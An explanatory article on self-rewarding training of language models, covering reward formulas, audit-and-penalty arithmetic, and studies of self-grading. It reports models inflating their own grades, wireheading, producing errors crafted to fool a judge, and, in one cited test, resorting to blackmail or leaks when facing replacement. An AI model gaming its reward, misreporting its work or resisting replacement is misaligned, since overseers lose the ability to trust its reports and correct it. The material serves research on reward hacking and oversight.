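# When models grade their own work in self-rewarding training loops

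## How a model can set its own reward, and when checking makes honesty pay

In self-rewarding training, a language model's own judgments or answers supply some or all of the reward, the number that training pushes the model to increase. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by making attempts and receiving scores for them. Those scores have usually come from people or from automatic checks against known answers. When they come from the model being trained, the party that gains from a good report also writes it. Tax authorities and environmental regulators have dealt with this problem for decades, and much of their experience concerns how often to check reports and how heavily to penalize false ones.

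### The training loop

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual training sequence. A model first learns to predict the next fragment of text, over trillions of fragments, then learns to reproduce example answers, and finally goes through reinforcement learning. At this last stage researchers call the model a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt.

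In each round of training, the policy receives a prompt, such as a request to multiply 17 by 24, and produces several answers by random sampling, so that they differ. A scoring procedure gives each answer a reward. The training program calculates each answer's advantage by comparing its reward with those of the other answers to the same prompt. It then adjusts the policy's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

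*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for a widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one answer out of four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantage is 1.73 for the correct answer and -0.58 for each wrong one. The update multiplies each advantage by the gradient of that answer's log-probability, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights makes the answer more likely. Further terms keep each step small and hold the policy near a reference copy of itself.

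This arithmetic works the same way wherever the reward comes from, but it depends on the rewards within a group being different. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* that when every attempt in a group passes, or every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the group contributes no reward signal. The same would happen if a policy came to give all its answers the top grade. Its reward would be perfect, and training would no longer move it in any direction, including back towards the task.

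### Four routes from the model to its own reward

In standard training, a policy can affect its reward only through its answers. People compare pairs of answers and a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, or a program checks sums against an answer key and code against a test suite. In self-rewarding training, the policy can also affect its reward in other ways.

In the most direct setup, the model's grade is the reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) analyses a model that writes an answer and then a self-grade between 0 and 1, with training reinforcing the two together. Suppose accurate grading of imperfect work earns at most r on average, where r is below 1. A grade of 1 earns 1, whatever the answer. Writing the top grade therefore earns at least 1 - r more on average than accurate grading in every round, and no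 later reward can make up the difference, because the top grade is available in later rounds too. Africa and Ting call this wireheading, which means raising the reward by controlling the measurement that produces it. It is a special case of reward hacking, which covers any way of raising the reward without doing the task better.

A model can also judge several of its own answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), the model samples four answers to a prompt and then scores each out of 5 in separate calls. The best and worst answers form a pair, and training raises the probability of the best relative to the worst. Inflating all the scores gains nothing, since only their order counts and the training pairs contain answers but no grades. Answers may still drift slowly towards whatever the judge overrates.

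Wu and colleagues limit how much a model's judgments of its own work can change its reward. Their model repairs bugs in real software, and the software's tests decide whether an attempt passes. The model then compares only attempts with the same test result. In the main version, its judgment changes a failed attempt's reward by at most 0.15, so no failed attempt can outrank a passing one. A 14-billion-parameter model solved 34.7% of the tasks in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified after this training, compared with 32.1% after training on test results alone. Some of the information came from outside the model, because it saw the correct repair when comparing attempts, though not when making repairs.

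Majority voting rewards answers without judging them. *TTRL* (2025) describes training in which an answer earns 1 if it matches the model's most frequent answer to the prompt and 0 otherwise. If five samples out of eight give 408 for the product of 17 and 24, those five earn the reward. If five give 398 instead, training reinforces the mistake just as strongly. More sampling reduces chance errors in the vote, but it doesn't correct the bias when the model's most probable answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) observes that this bias generally cannot be identified without outside supervision.

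The remaining route is to score the self-report itself. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), the model writes a proof and grades it, and a verifier, a separate model that scores proofs, grades the same proof. If the self-grade is s′ and the verifier's grade is s, the accuracy part of the reward is 1 - |s′ - s|. A model that claims 1 for a proof the verifier scores 0 earns nothing on that part. The self-grade still affects the reward, but only through its agreement with the verifier, so the method depends on how good the verifier is.

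### Why developers want this, and what the hope rests on

The most obvious reason to have a model grade its own work is cost. Yang and colleagues note that each new task needs an answer, a test or a human preference before a model can train on it, and that human evaluation gets more expensive as models' chains of reasoning get longer. The Chinese company DeepSeek gives the same reason in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its report on a flagship model. For tasks that no simple program can check, the network that writes the answers also judges them, and training improves both skills. DeepSeek reports that this needed only a small set of human annotations, whereas the older method needs many.

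Yuan and colleagues have a more ambitious reason for letting a model set its own reward. They argue that a reward learned from human preferences may be "bottlenecked by human performance level", and that a model meant to outperform people would need better feedback than people can give.

Training a model on rewards it sets itself can work. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-parameter model a document describing desirable behaviour, then had it write about 14,000 practice prompts, write the marking criteria for them, and mark its own answers. In one outside test, the model runs a company's email, faces replacement, and can resort to blackmail, leak information or let someone die by failing to act. The average rate of these behaviours fell from 79.1% to 9.0% after reinforcement learning on the self-marked answers. But when the model marked only for general agreement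 with the document, without the task-specific criteria, its score for carrying out harmful requests on another test rose from 22.6 to 26.7.

Self-rewarding training relies on the idea that judging an answer can be easier than producing one, a difference researchers call the generation-verification gap. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) separates three kinds. A computational gap exists where a solution is hard to find but quick to check, as with many puzzles. An aesthetic gap exists where readers can recognise good prose that they could not write. A factual gap exists where a name is easier to recognise than to recall. To study the factual gap, the researchers trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested recall and recognition as training went on. Recognition consistently came first, and recall usually caught up with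 enough exposure. Tests of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 on stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers showed the same order. The advantage of judging over producing therefore depends partly on how far learning has progressed, and a self-improvement method that relies on the gap may use it up. Davidson and colleagues also found that a model retrained on a changed fact gave the new answer when asked, but accepted both the new and the old answers as correct when judging.

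Developers also need to know how much of the gap a given judge can exploit. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) uses "gap" to mean a shortfall, the share of problems for which at least one sampled answer is right minus the share for which the verifier picks a right one. If the model finds a correct answer to 80 problems in 100 and the verifier selects a correct one for 60, the gap is 20 percentage points.

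Several papers give evidence that models are not generally better at judging work than at producing it. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reviews the literature and reports that most work does find checking easier than producing. But it argues that writing the standard for judging is itself a form of producing, and that models' standards fail mostly by leaving things out, which a reviewer easily misses. This matters for schemes like that of Zhang and colleagues, in which the model also writes the criteria. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that on two popular benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and MATH, models judged single answers as true or false about as accurately as they answered the questions themselves. Smaller models were worse at judging. Shao and colleagues began their work on proofs because they saw no advantage for judging there. Models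 trained on final answers often accepted proofs with obvious logical flaws.

Africa and Ting's argument applies even to a model that could grade itself without error, because it concerns which grade earns more reward. Judging accurately and being rewarded for reporting that judgment are separate conditions, and whether the second holds can be calculated.

### The break-even condition

Let s be the true score of an answer, as an independent measure (the ground truth) would give it, and let the model report s + d, where d is the overclaim. An honest report has d = 0. An audit compares the report with the ground truth, and it happens with probability p. Without an audit the report pays what it claims, s + d. With one, it pays the true score minus a penalty of F times the overclaim, s - Fd. The expected reward, the average over many such reports, is

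(1 - p)(s + d) + p(s - Fd) = s + d(1 - p - pF).

An honest report earns s. Overclaiming by d changes the expected reward by d(1 - p - pF), which is negative when the audit rate p exceeds 1/(1 + F). This threshold does not depend on d. Below it, any overclaim raises the expected reward, and the largest possible overclaim raises it most. The table applies this condition to an answer with a true score of 0.6 and a claim of 1.0.

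| Penalty F | Audit rate at which honesty breaks even | Reward when an audit catches the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 4 | 20% | -1.0 |
| 49 | 2% | -19.0 |

Counting confirms the last row. At an audit rate of 2%, an average of 49 overclaims get through for each one caught, so a penalty of 49 times the overclaim exactly cancels the gain from those 49. With F = 0, an audit only restores the true score, so honesty yields as much reward as overclaiming only if audits cover every case.

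Too few audits also weaken the reward for good work. Suppose the model always reports the maximum score of 1, so that d = 1 - s. The expected reward then rises by only p(1 + F) for each point of true quality. With no audits, as in Africa and Ting's case, it does not rise at all, and a nonsense answer earns as much as a good one.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, reach an equivalent condition for models in general. Their "deterrence margin" is the audit probability times the gap between the rewards for good and for detected bad behaviour, minus the gain from behaving badly. They use "incentive" to mean only that the training signal makes a behaviour more probable, not that the model reasons about rewards. They add that deterrence can be unstable if the auditor is also a model trained on rewards and audits use resources. Once nearly all reports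 are honest, auditing mostly consumes resources and produces false alarms, so training pushes the audit rate down again, which weakens deterrence.

### Can severity stand in for frequency?

In the formula, a larger F can make up for a smaller p. The economist Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of a 1968 essay, drew out what this means for policy. He treated an offence as a choice under risk, made when its expected benefit exceeds that of the alternatives. Catching more offenders takes police, judges and juries, while raising a fine costs society almost nothing, since the money only changes hands. If offenders are risk neutral, meaning they care only about the average outcome, the cheapest policy is to let the probability of conviction fall towards zero and raise the punishment to match. Becker did not think real offenders were risk neutral. People with experience of the courts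 commonly held that certainty deters more than severity, and estimates for seven American felonies mostly supported them. In Becker's model, this means that offenders prefer risk, so rare but severe punishment is no longer the best policy.

Reinforcement learning is meant to maximise average reward, so a policy trained this way looks at first like the theory's risk-neutral offender. If it is one, a 2% audit rate with a penalty of 49 should deter cheating as well as a 50% rate with a penalty of 1, with one twenty-fifth as many audits. Experiments that vary the audit rate and the penalty separately can test this prediction.

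The GRPO formula gives a reason to doubt this. Suppose a group contains eight answers of equal true quality, four honest and four with the same overclaim, and each is audited with probability 2% at F = 49. Both kinds receive the same average reward. But in about 92% of such groups no audit hits an overclaim, and after division by the standard deviation each overclaim has an advantage of +1 and each honest report -1. When an audit does catch one, its advantage is about -2.6 and that of the other seven is about +0.4, honest or not. Multiplying the penalty by a thousand would barely change those figures, because a single outlier among eight cannot fall more than 2.65 standard deviations below the mean. Over all groups, the average advantage of an overclaim is roughly +0.9, so training would reinforce exaggeration even at the break-even point. Subtracting the mean without dividing, as some methods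 do, removes this cap. The calculation should therefore include the rule for turning rewards into advantages, along with p and F.

Tax returns and emissions reports can show how such checks work in practice. Becker named tax evasion among the offences his theory covers, and Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo built the standard model of it on the same lines in 1972. A taxpayer states an income and owes tax on that figure. A factory reports its emissions, often from its own instruments or calculations, and faces charges or closure if the figure is too high. Both gain by reporting too little, whereas a self-grading model gains by reporting too much, but the algebra is the same with the sign reversed. Both systems also have third-party reports, which the formula leaves out. An employer tells the tax office what it paid in wages, and an independent instrument can measure the air. A taxpayer can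 read about the penalty before filing, but a penalty changes a model's weights only after an audit has caught an overclaim that the model actually produced.

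## An experiment in which the model's grade was its reward

The simplest case of the break-even condition is training without any audits, where a model's own grade is the whole reward. Africa and Ting set up this case and compared it with two others in which the grade had no effect on the reward. They used two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

### Three reward rules for the same tasks

The models worked on three tasks. For sentiment, they labelled film reviews as positive or negative. For arithmetic, they solved single-digit problems, and only exact answers counted. For summarization, they condensed news articles into one sentence each, and a program scored the results with ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary.

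In the control condition, the model wrote only an answer, and the answer's true score was the reward. In a second condition, which Africa and Ting call "Honest", the model also graded its answer between 0 and 1, but the reward was still the true score. The third condition used the same prompt and the same two steps, but the model's grade was the reward.

Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. Africa and Ting trained with REINFORCE, which is older than GRPO and compares each reward with a running average of recent rewards instead of with a group. Each update raised or lowered the probability of the answer and the grade together, so a high grade reinforced whatever answer came before it.

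### What the lemma predicts

Africa and Ting's lemma puts the argument for always writing the top grade into algebra, with r again the most that accurate grading earns per round on average. Let γ be the weight of the next round's reward relative to this round's, at least 0 and below 1. A policy that always writes the top grade earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 - γ). A policy that grades accurately once and collects the maximum ever after earns at most r + γ/(1 - γ). The difference is

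1/(1 - γ) - [r + γ/(1 - γ)] = 1 - r > 0.

The future terms cancel, whatever the value of γ.

The lemma concerns only grades, so it predicts inflation but not what happens to the answers. It also describes the best possible policy, which 500 rounds of training may not reach. If a model answers everything correctly, accurate grading already earns a reward of 1, so inflating grades adds nothing.

### Results

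The clearest divergence came on summarization. The table gives approximate figures, with rewards and true scores for Llama.

| Condition | Source of the reward | Result on summarization |
|---|---|---|
| Control | True score | Reward and true score both 0.20 |
| Grade ignored | True score | Grade inflation 0.55 |
| Grade rewarded | Self-grade | Reward 0.95, true score 0.05, grade inflation 0.92 |

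Inflation on sentiment was about 0.20 when the grade was the reward. When training ignored the grade, inflation on sentiment and arithmetic was near zero or negative, meaning that some grades were too low. According to Africa and Ting, Llama mostly abandoned the task once its grade was the reward. Mistral also inflated its grades but still got 75% of the arithmetic right.

### Manipulation or missing information?

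When the model's grade is its reward, the reward depends on whether an answer is right only to the extent that the model's grades track quality. Once nearly every grade is high, the reward barely distinguishes good answers from bad ones. The model could then fail to improve, or its answers could get worse, for lack of that information. The summarization result therefore doesn't necessarily show that the model stopped doing its task because cheating earned more reward.

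Africa and Ting argue that the second and third conditions differ only in whether the grade controls the reward. The prompts and grading step are the same, but letting the grade control the reward also removes the true score from training, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations for low accuracy. It could help to add a condition with a reward, such as a random number, that depends on neither the answer nor the grade. If summaries got just as bad there, the loss of information would be enough to explain the decline.

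The same problem affects their reading of Mistral's arithmetic. They suggest that capable models may treat task learning and wireheading as additive sources of reward. In this condition, though, a correct sum brings no reward by itself. Mistral may have kept an ability it had before training, or its early grades may have been accurate enough to reinforce correct answers.

The evidence on grades is stronger. The model graded itself in both conditions, so the act of grading cannot explain the difference between them. On summarization, rewarding the grade added about 0.37 to the inflation. If true scores when grades were ignored were about 0.20, the same as in the control, then roughly 0.2 of that increase came from higher grades and 0.15 from worse summaries. The sentiment result is smaller but clearer, because inflation was about 0.20 when the grade was the reward and absent when it was not.

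### Why summaries fared worst

Africa and Ting's explanation is that honest work is unlikely to earn reward on ambiguous tasks, so the certain reward of a top grade becomes attractive earlier in training. Another, simpler reason is that grades stop at 1, so inflation cannot exceed 1 minus the true score. Mistral got 75% of its sums right, so it could inflate those grades by at most 0.25, while summaries with a true score of 0.05 left room for 0.95. A model that gives itself full marks on everything will show the most inflation where its true scores are lowest, whether or not the task is ambiguous.

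A larger experiment on school mathematics, where each problem has one right answer, supports this. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3 models judge their own answers without a reference answer, then trained them to prefer the answers they had accepted over those they had rejected. The share of answers that a 4-billion-parameter model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%, leaving a gap of 74 percentage points. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by making the models answer in a short format without reasoning. When the models could reason at length, their accuracy before training was between 76% and 88%, and the gap after training was only 9 to 13 points.

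Ambiguity affects what the inflation figure means. A good summary can use different words from the reference and get a low ROUGE score, and even the control, which trained on ROUGE directly, reached only about 0.20. A model that gives a decent summary 0.75 may be using a different scale from ROUGE, so some of the 0.55 inflation seen when grades were ignored may not be overconfidence. This mismatch exists in both conditions, so it should largely cancel in a comparison between them.

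On open-ended tasks, training can also reward features that readers don't want. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that models trained directly on a self-verification signal began inserting stray non-English tokens into their stories.

### Overconfidence without a reward for it

Ignoring the grade is equivalent to auditing every case with no penalty. Overclaiming then has no effect on the reward, so on average training pushes the grade neither up nor down. Removing the incentive to exaggerate does not correct a model that already overrates its work. Correcting it would require training that rewards accurate self-grades, as DeepSeekMath-V2's does.

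Small models often start out overconfident. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven of them 524 trivia questions and requested a confidence from 0 to 100%. The seven included versions of both models in Africa and Ting's experiment. On average, the models stated at least 95% confidence for about 92% of their answers, although most of them got only 59% to 76% of the questions right. Their confidence tended to be lower on harder questions, with a correlation of 0.50, so they had some information about difficulty, but it barely showed in their stated confidence. Cacioli used one simple prompt and took each model's most probable output, and other prompts might do better.

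In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) traced some of this overconfidence to a small set of parts inside two 3-billion-parameter models. These parts, mostly in the middle and later layers, raise the model's stated confidence after a wrong answer. At least 80% of the most influential ones recurred across question sets. Adjusting the set while a model wrote its confidence reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.49 to 0.11 in the Qwen model. The study did not reward either model for high grades.

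Training on correctness alone can make a model more overconfident. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a reward for right answers only. Its average confidence on a set of competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its overconfidence also increased. They explain that the expected reward is highest when the policy puts all its probability on one correct answer, and that a policy trained to this certainty can stay certain on new problems that it gets wrong. The grade and the answer also share the same weights, so a change that improves one can affect the other.

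Overconfidence is hard to train away partly because training can reinforce a low grade only if the model writes one. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from three models and found that fewer than 5% stated a confidence below 0.5. They prove that the update to each confidence value is proportional to how often the model produces it. The same rule contributes to grade inflation when the grade is the reward, because a model that often writes high grades gives training many examples to reinforce.

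An inflated grade can also cause errors without entering a reward. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) studied systems that store past answers with self-assigned scores and consult them on later tasks, without any change to the weights. If a system relies more on memories with higher scores, an inflated score gives a wrong answer more influence, even when the search for memories ignores scores. On a benchmark of database queries, a system without memory solved 52.4% of the tasks and one with self-graded memory solved 54.0%. Correcting inflated scores, without access to the right answers, raised the latter to 56.9%, so inflation had removed much of the benefit of memory.

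### What larger experiments add

Africa and Ting's experiment shows that ordinary training can lead a model to the top grade within 500 rounds, without anyone telling it to cheat. It gives little idea of how often this happens, because the paper covers two models of similar size and doesn't state how many times each run was repeated. Repetition matters because results can differ between runs. In Zhou's experiment with the 12-billion-parameter model Gemma-3, the share of answers the model accepted rose by 16 to 21 percentage points in three of five runs, with no significant change in accuracy, and did not rise in the other two.

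The experiment also doesn't show how more capable models would behave. Africa and Ting note that such models might resist inflation or exploit the measurement less visibly. They also warn that a model that understands how people use its grades could inflate them to influence its deployment, even if the grades never affect its reward. The inflation in their experiment doesn't require this understanding, because directly reinforcing high grades is enough to produce it.

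In a control, Zhou replaced the model's verdict with exact correctness as the training signal. The acceptance rate stayed flat and accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points, which links the inflation to the self-judged reward. The inflation also took a different form from Africa and Ting's. Zhou's training pairs contained answers but no grades, so training shaped the model's answers. A copy of the judge from before training accepted 65% of the untrained 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers and 89% of its wrong answers after the first round of training. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the later wrong answers. The model had learned to make errors that look right, which are harder to spot than uniformly perfect grades.

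The order in which the judge worked made a large difference. It still accepted 72% of the wrong answers when told to recompute the solution and reject doubtful answers. That fell to 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing, even though it could see the submitted answer throughout. This method requires a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that can be matched exactly, so it wouldn't transfer easily to summaries.

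Self-judged rewards can also produce real gains when training doesn't update the judge. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) used a fixed copy of Qwen 2.5 7B to judge a second copy as it trained on puzzles that involve making a target number from a given set of numbers. They tried four judging prompts. With the three less explicit prompts, the model in training learned to give answers that fooled the judge. With the fourth and strictest, its performance rose by about 20% over the starting model, similar to the gain when a program checked the answers.

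In *RecurSE*, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested a looser separation with a 9-billion-parameter model. The model judged answers against lists of criteria, and a copy of it, updated at every step, scored those judgments to supply the reward. When both gave yes-or-no verdicts, training made "yes" more common in general. The reward rose from 0.47 to 0.70, but accuracy stayed at 73%. When the copy instead gave a score from 0 to 4, the reward rose from 0.48 to 0.66 and accuracy improved from 72% to 79%. The new format removed an easy way for a habit of saying "yes" to raise the reward.

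Even then, the copy's scores were most accurate around step 130 and got worse afterwards. By step 200 the model was still improving on a set of hard criteria, but its accuracy on the full set had dropped from 95.3% at the best checkpoint to 89.7%, below the 92.1% it had before training. Liu and colleagues could see when to stop only because they had kept a small set of human-checked judgments out of the reward.

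## Meta's self-rewarding language models

Self-rewarding training takes its name from a method that Yuan and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, published in January 2024. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) had already used a model's judgments to train a separate reward model, which then stayed fixed. Yuan and colleagues used one network to both write answers and judge them, and updated it after every round, so the judge changed along with the answers. Researchers have since trained the judge itself, adapted the method to mathematics, and tried to make a model's different ways of judging agree.

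### One round of training

The method needs some human data to start. Yuan and colleagues took 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection in which people also ranked several answers to the same prompt. They trained the open model Llama 2 70B on these answers, then had it score other answers in the collection and justify the scores. They kept 1,630 judgments whose scores matched the human ranking and trained a fresh copy of Llama 2 on both the human-written answers and these judgments.

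A separate chat model then writes new prompts. For each prompt, the model being trained writes four answers and scores each one three times, and the researchers average the scores. An answer can earn up to five points, one each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form a training pair, unless those scores are equal. The first round produced 3,964 pairs and the next produced 6,942.

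Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. It compares both probabilities with those of a frozen copy of the model and needs no separate reward model. The updated model then answers and judges the next batch of prompts.

The loop depends heavily on the judge's initial setup. When Yuan and colleagues left out the judging examples, most scores were 4, and the first round yielded only 541 usable pairs. The rubric's wording also mattered. Before any training in judging, the model ordered 65.1% of answer pairs as people had when it used the five-point rubric, but only 26.6% when it chose among five descriptions of quality.

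### Results over three versions

The table shows the model's win rates against GPT-4 Turbo after training on the human-based examples and after each of two self-rewarded rounds. GPT-4 judged which model's answer was better on each of the 805 prompts in the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark.

| Version | Win rate | Answer pairs ordered as people ordered them | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
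| Human-based examples only | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| One self-rewarded round | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| Two self-rewarded rounds | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The paper's most original finding was that the judge improved without further examples of judging. But the examples filtered by human rankings had raised its accuracy by 13.6 percentage points, and the two self-rewarded rounds added only 3.0. When the final version gave an answer full marks, people had ranked that answer best 43% of the time. Picking at random would have matched people's top choice about 35% of the time, since each prompt had 2.85 ranked answers on average.

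Answers also more than doubled in length, and model judges tend to rate long answers higher. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) repeated the method on a smaller model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. Over three rounds, the model's plain win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, while its answers grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 23.5% to 26.7% in the first round but then fell back to 24.0%, so most of the apparent progress on this model came from longer answers.

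Yuan and colleagues checked GPT-4's verdicts against human ones. They compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and preferred those from later versions by growing margins. The test was small, and people can also favour longer answers. On tests with fixed answers, performance fell during the self-rewarded rounds, from 60.3% to 57.7% on school mathematics and from 35.5% to 31.9% on factual questions. The researchers concluded that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. They also used an outside judge during training, Anthropic's Claude 2, to compare successive checkpoints and decide when each round should stop.

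### Judging the judgments

A judge that doesn't improve limits how much the answers can improve. As answers get better, more of them score close to 5, and the best and worst in a group differ less in quality. The remaining differences in score come increasingly from chance and from the judge's fixed biases, such as favoring longer answers. Training still reinforces those differences, so real progress slows and answers can start to score well because of the judge's errors. In the original method, the judge could improve only as a side effect of training on answers.

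*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), also from Meta, added pairs of judgments to the training data. The model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, judges each answer 11 times. For each prompt, it takes the answer whose scores vary most and compares the judgments of that answer two at a time, choosing the one that applies the rubric better. The best and worst judgments then form a DPO pair. To keep answers from getting longer, the researchers preferred the shortest answer among those with nearly the top score and rejected the longest among those with nearly the lowest.

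Over four rounds, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, again with GPT-4 as judge. Self-rewarding with the same length control, but without judgments of judgments, reached 35.5%. Training the judge therefore accounts for about 4 of the 16.5 points gained. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder prompts, the two methods' final scores were 29.1% and 27.3%, with margins of error of about 2 points each, so the difference could be chance.

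The extra layer also inflated the scores. When two judgments gave different scores, the model chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after one round of training. In two rounds, the judge's average score for answers from the unchanged starting model rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5, although the quality of those answers was constant. Judgments, unlike answers, contain scores, so a preference for judgments with high scores trains the model to give high scores. The researchers trained the judge in only the first two rounds. Its agreement with human rankings rose early on, but the gain did not last. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026), a survey of later work, still lists biases shared between judge and meta-judge among the unsolved problems.

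### Mathematics, one step at a time

The original method helped little with mathematics, where a single score for a long solution gives little indication of which step was wrong. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the model judge individual steps. At each point in a solution, the model proposes six possible next steps and compares them in pairs. The step with the most wins continues the solution, and the best and worst steps form a DPO pair. If all six tie, the model goes back one step.

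The researchers chose step comparisons because even a stronger model, GPT-4o, was unreliable at scoring whole solutions. Its agreement with people was 0.32 when it scored complete solutions and 0.88 when it compared steps.

After three self-rewarded rounds, the average accuracy of a 72-billion-parameter model on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.9% to 60.6%. With ordinary self-rewarding, the same base model fell from 57.1% to 55.8%. The benchmarks are scored against known answers, so a judge's preferences can't explain these results. But the average gives each benchmark equal weight, and about four fifths of the gain came from solving eight more problems in two competition sets that have only 70 problems between them. On MATH, a much larger benchmark, the 72-billion-parameter model gained one percentage point, while a 7-billion-parameter version gained almost four.

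Most of the judging ability came from outside the loop. Before training, the larger model judged 73.4% of test comparisons correctly. Training on about 4,200 examples of judging raised this to 95.6%, and it was unchanged after three rounds of the loop, though the model's mathematics improved. To make those examples, Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on PRM800K, a collection of human labels for individual steps, and kept comparisons on which it agreed with OpenAI's o1, a stronger model. The test comparisons came from the same process, so the 95.6% measures agreement with those two models.

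### Two judges inside one model

DPO gives a model a second way to judge answers. Training makes some answers more probable than they were under the frozen copy, and the size of that change serves as a score. This implicit judge ranks answer A above answer B if the model's probability for A has grown by a larger factor than for B.

Zhou and colleagues compared this implicit judge with the rubric judge in the same Mistral model. The two disagreed on about half of all pairs, the rate expected if one of them had chosen at random. On a benchmark of human-checked preferences, the rubric judge was correct about 50% of the time in the weaker of two starting models and 60% in the stronger.

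Their remedy penalizes disagreement between the judges during training, applies DPO only to pairs on which they agree, and corrects for length. The weaker model's length-adjusted win rate rose from 10.8% to 24.9% over three rounds, compared with 10.7% after ordinary self-rewarding. Two judges can agree on a wrong answer, especially if they share weights, but here the verdicts they agreed on were right more often than those of either judge alone.

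### The case for the method

A model's own judge can outperform a separate reward model trained on human preferences. The same Mistral model reached only 15.9% when an outside reward model chose its training pairs. In the first round of the Meta-Rewarding experiment, the 8-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 27.9% when it chose its own pairs and 24.6% when a 34-billion-parameter reward model chose them. A separate reward model learns from other models' answers and may misjudge the policy's current ones, whereas a model that judges itself practises judging those answers. But this advantage depends on a competent judge, and the weaker Mistral model did better with the outside reward model than with ordinary self-rewarding.

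Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, provide mathematical guarantees for repeated rounds. Their model has no rubric. An answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, so the answers it is most likely to write earn the most. In each of T rounds, the model trains on n pairs of its own answers. A prompt counts as a failure if the final model gives its own most probable answer a probability of 1 - δ or less. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the share of failures is at most proportional to

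1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T-1)/2)].

Here c is the lowest probability the model gives its top answer to any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the runner-up. κ₀ is the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability the starting model gives its top answer. If that probability is 0.02 on every prompt, κ₀ is 50. With 10,000 pairs per round and c = 0.01, each extra round divides the term containing κ₀ by about 3.3. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor start, which a single round cannot reliably do.

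The formula supports a weaker conclusion, that extra rounds can cut the bound by at most half. Since c is the lowest confidence in any round, including the start, κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c, so the shrinking term is never larger than the constant term beside it.

The guarantee also covers only the model's confidence, not its correctness. A model that wrongly becomes 99% certain that 17 times 24 is 398 satisfies it. Greater confidence improves accuracy if the top answer is usually right, a condition that voting rewards also need. A rubric judge can prefer an answer that the model rarely writes, so the theorem doesn't explain Yuan and colleagues' results, although both methods have the same name.

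### Do models favour their own text?

A model might judge its own work too generously because the work is its own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of news articles. When two models judged the same pairs of summaries, with one summary from each model, their average preferences for their own work added up to more than 100%, so they could not both be right. GPT-4 also identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own text strengthened their preference for it roughly in proportion to how well they recognized it. Panickssery and colleagues note that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

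A model may choose its own answers often because they are better, not only because it is biased. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) criticizes plain win rates for this reason, and researchers now separate bias from quality in several ways. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) takes how often the judge prefers its own answer and subtracts how often that answer is truly better. A model that prefers its own answer 70% of the time, but whose answer is better only 60% of the time, has a bias of 10 points. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the rank that a model gives its own answers to medical questions with the average rank from outside judges.

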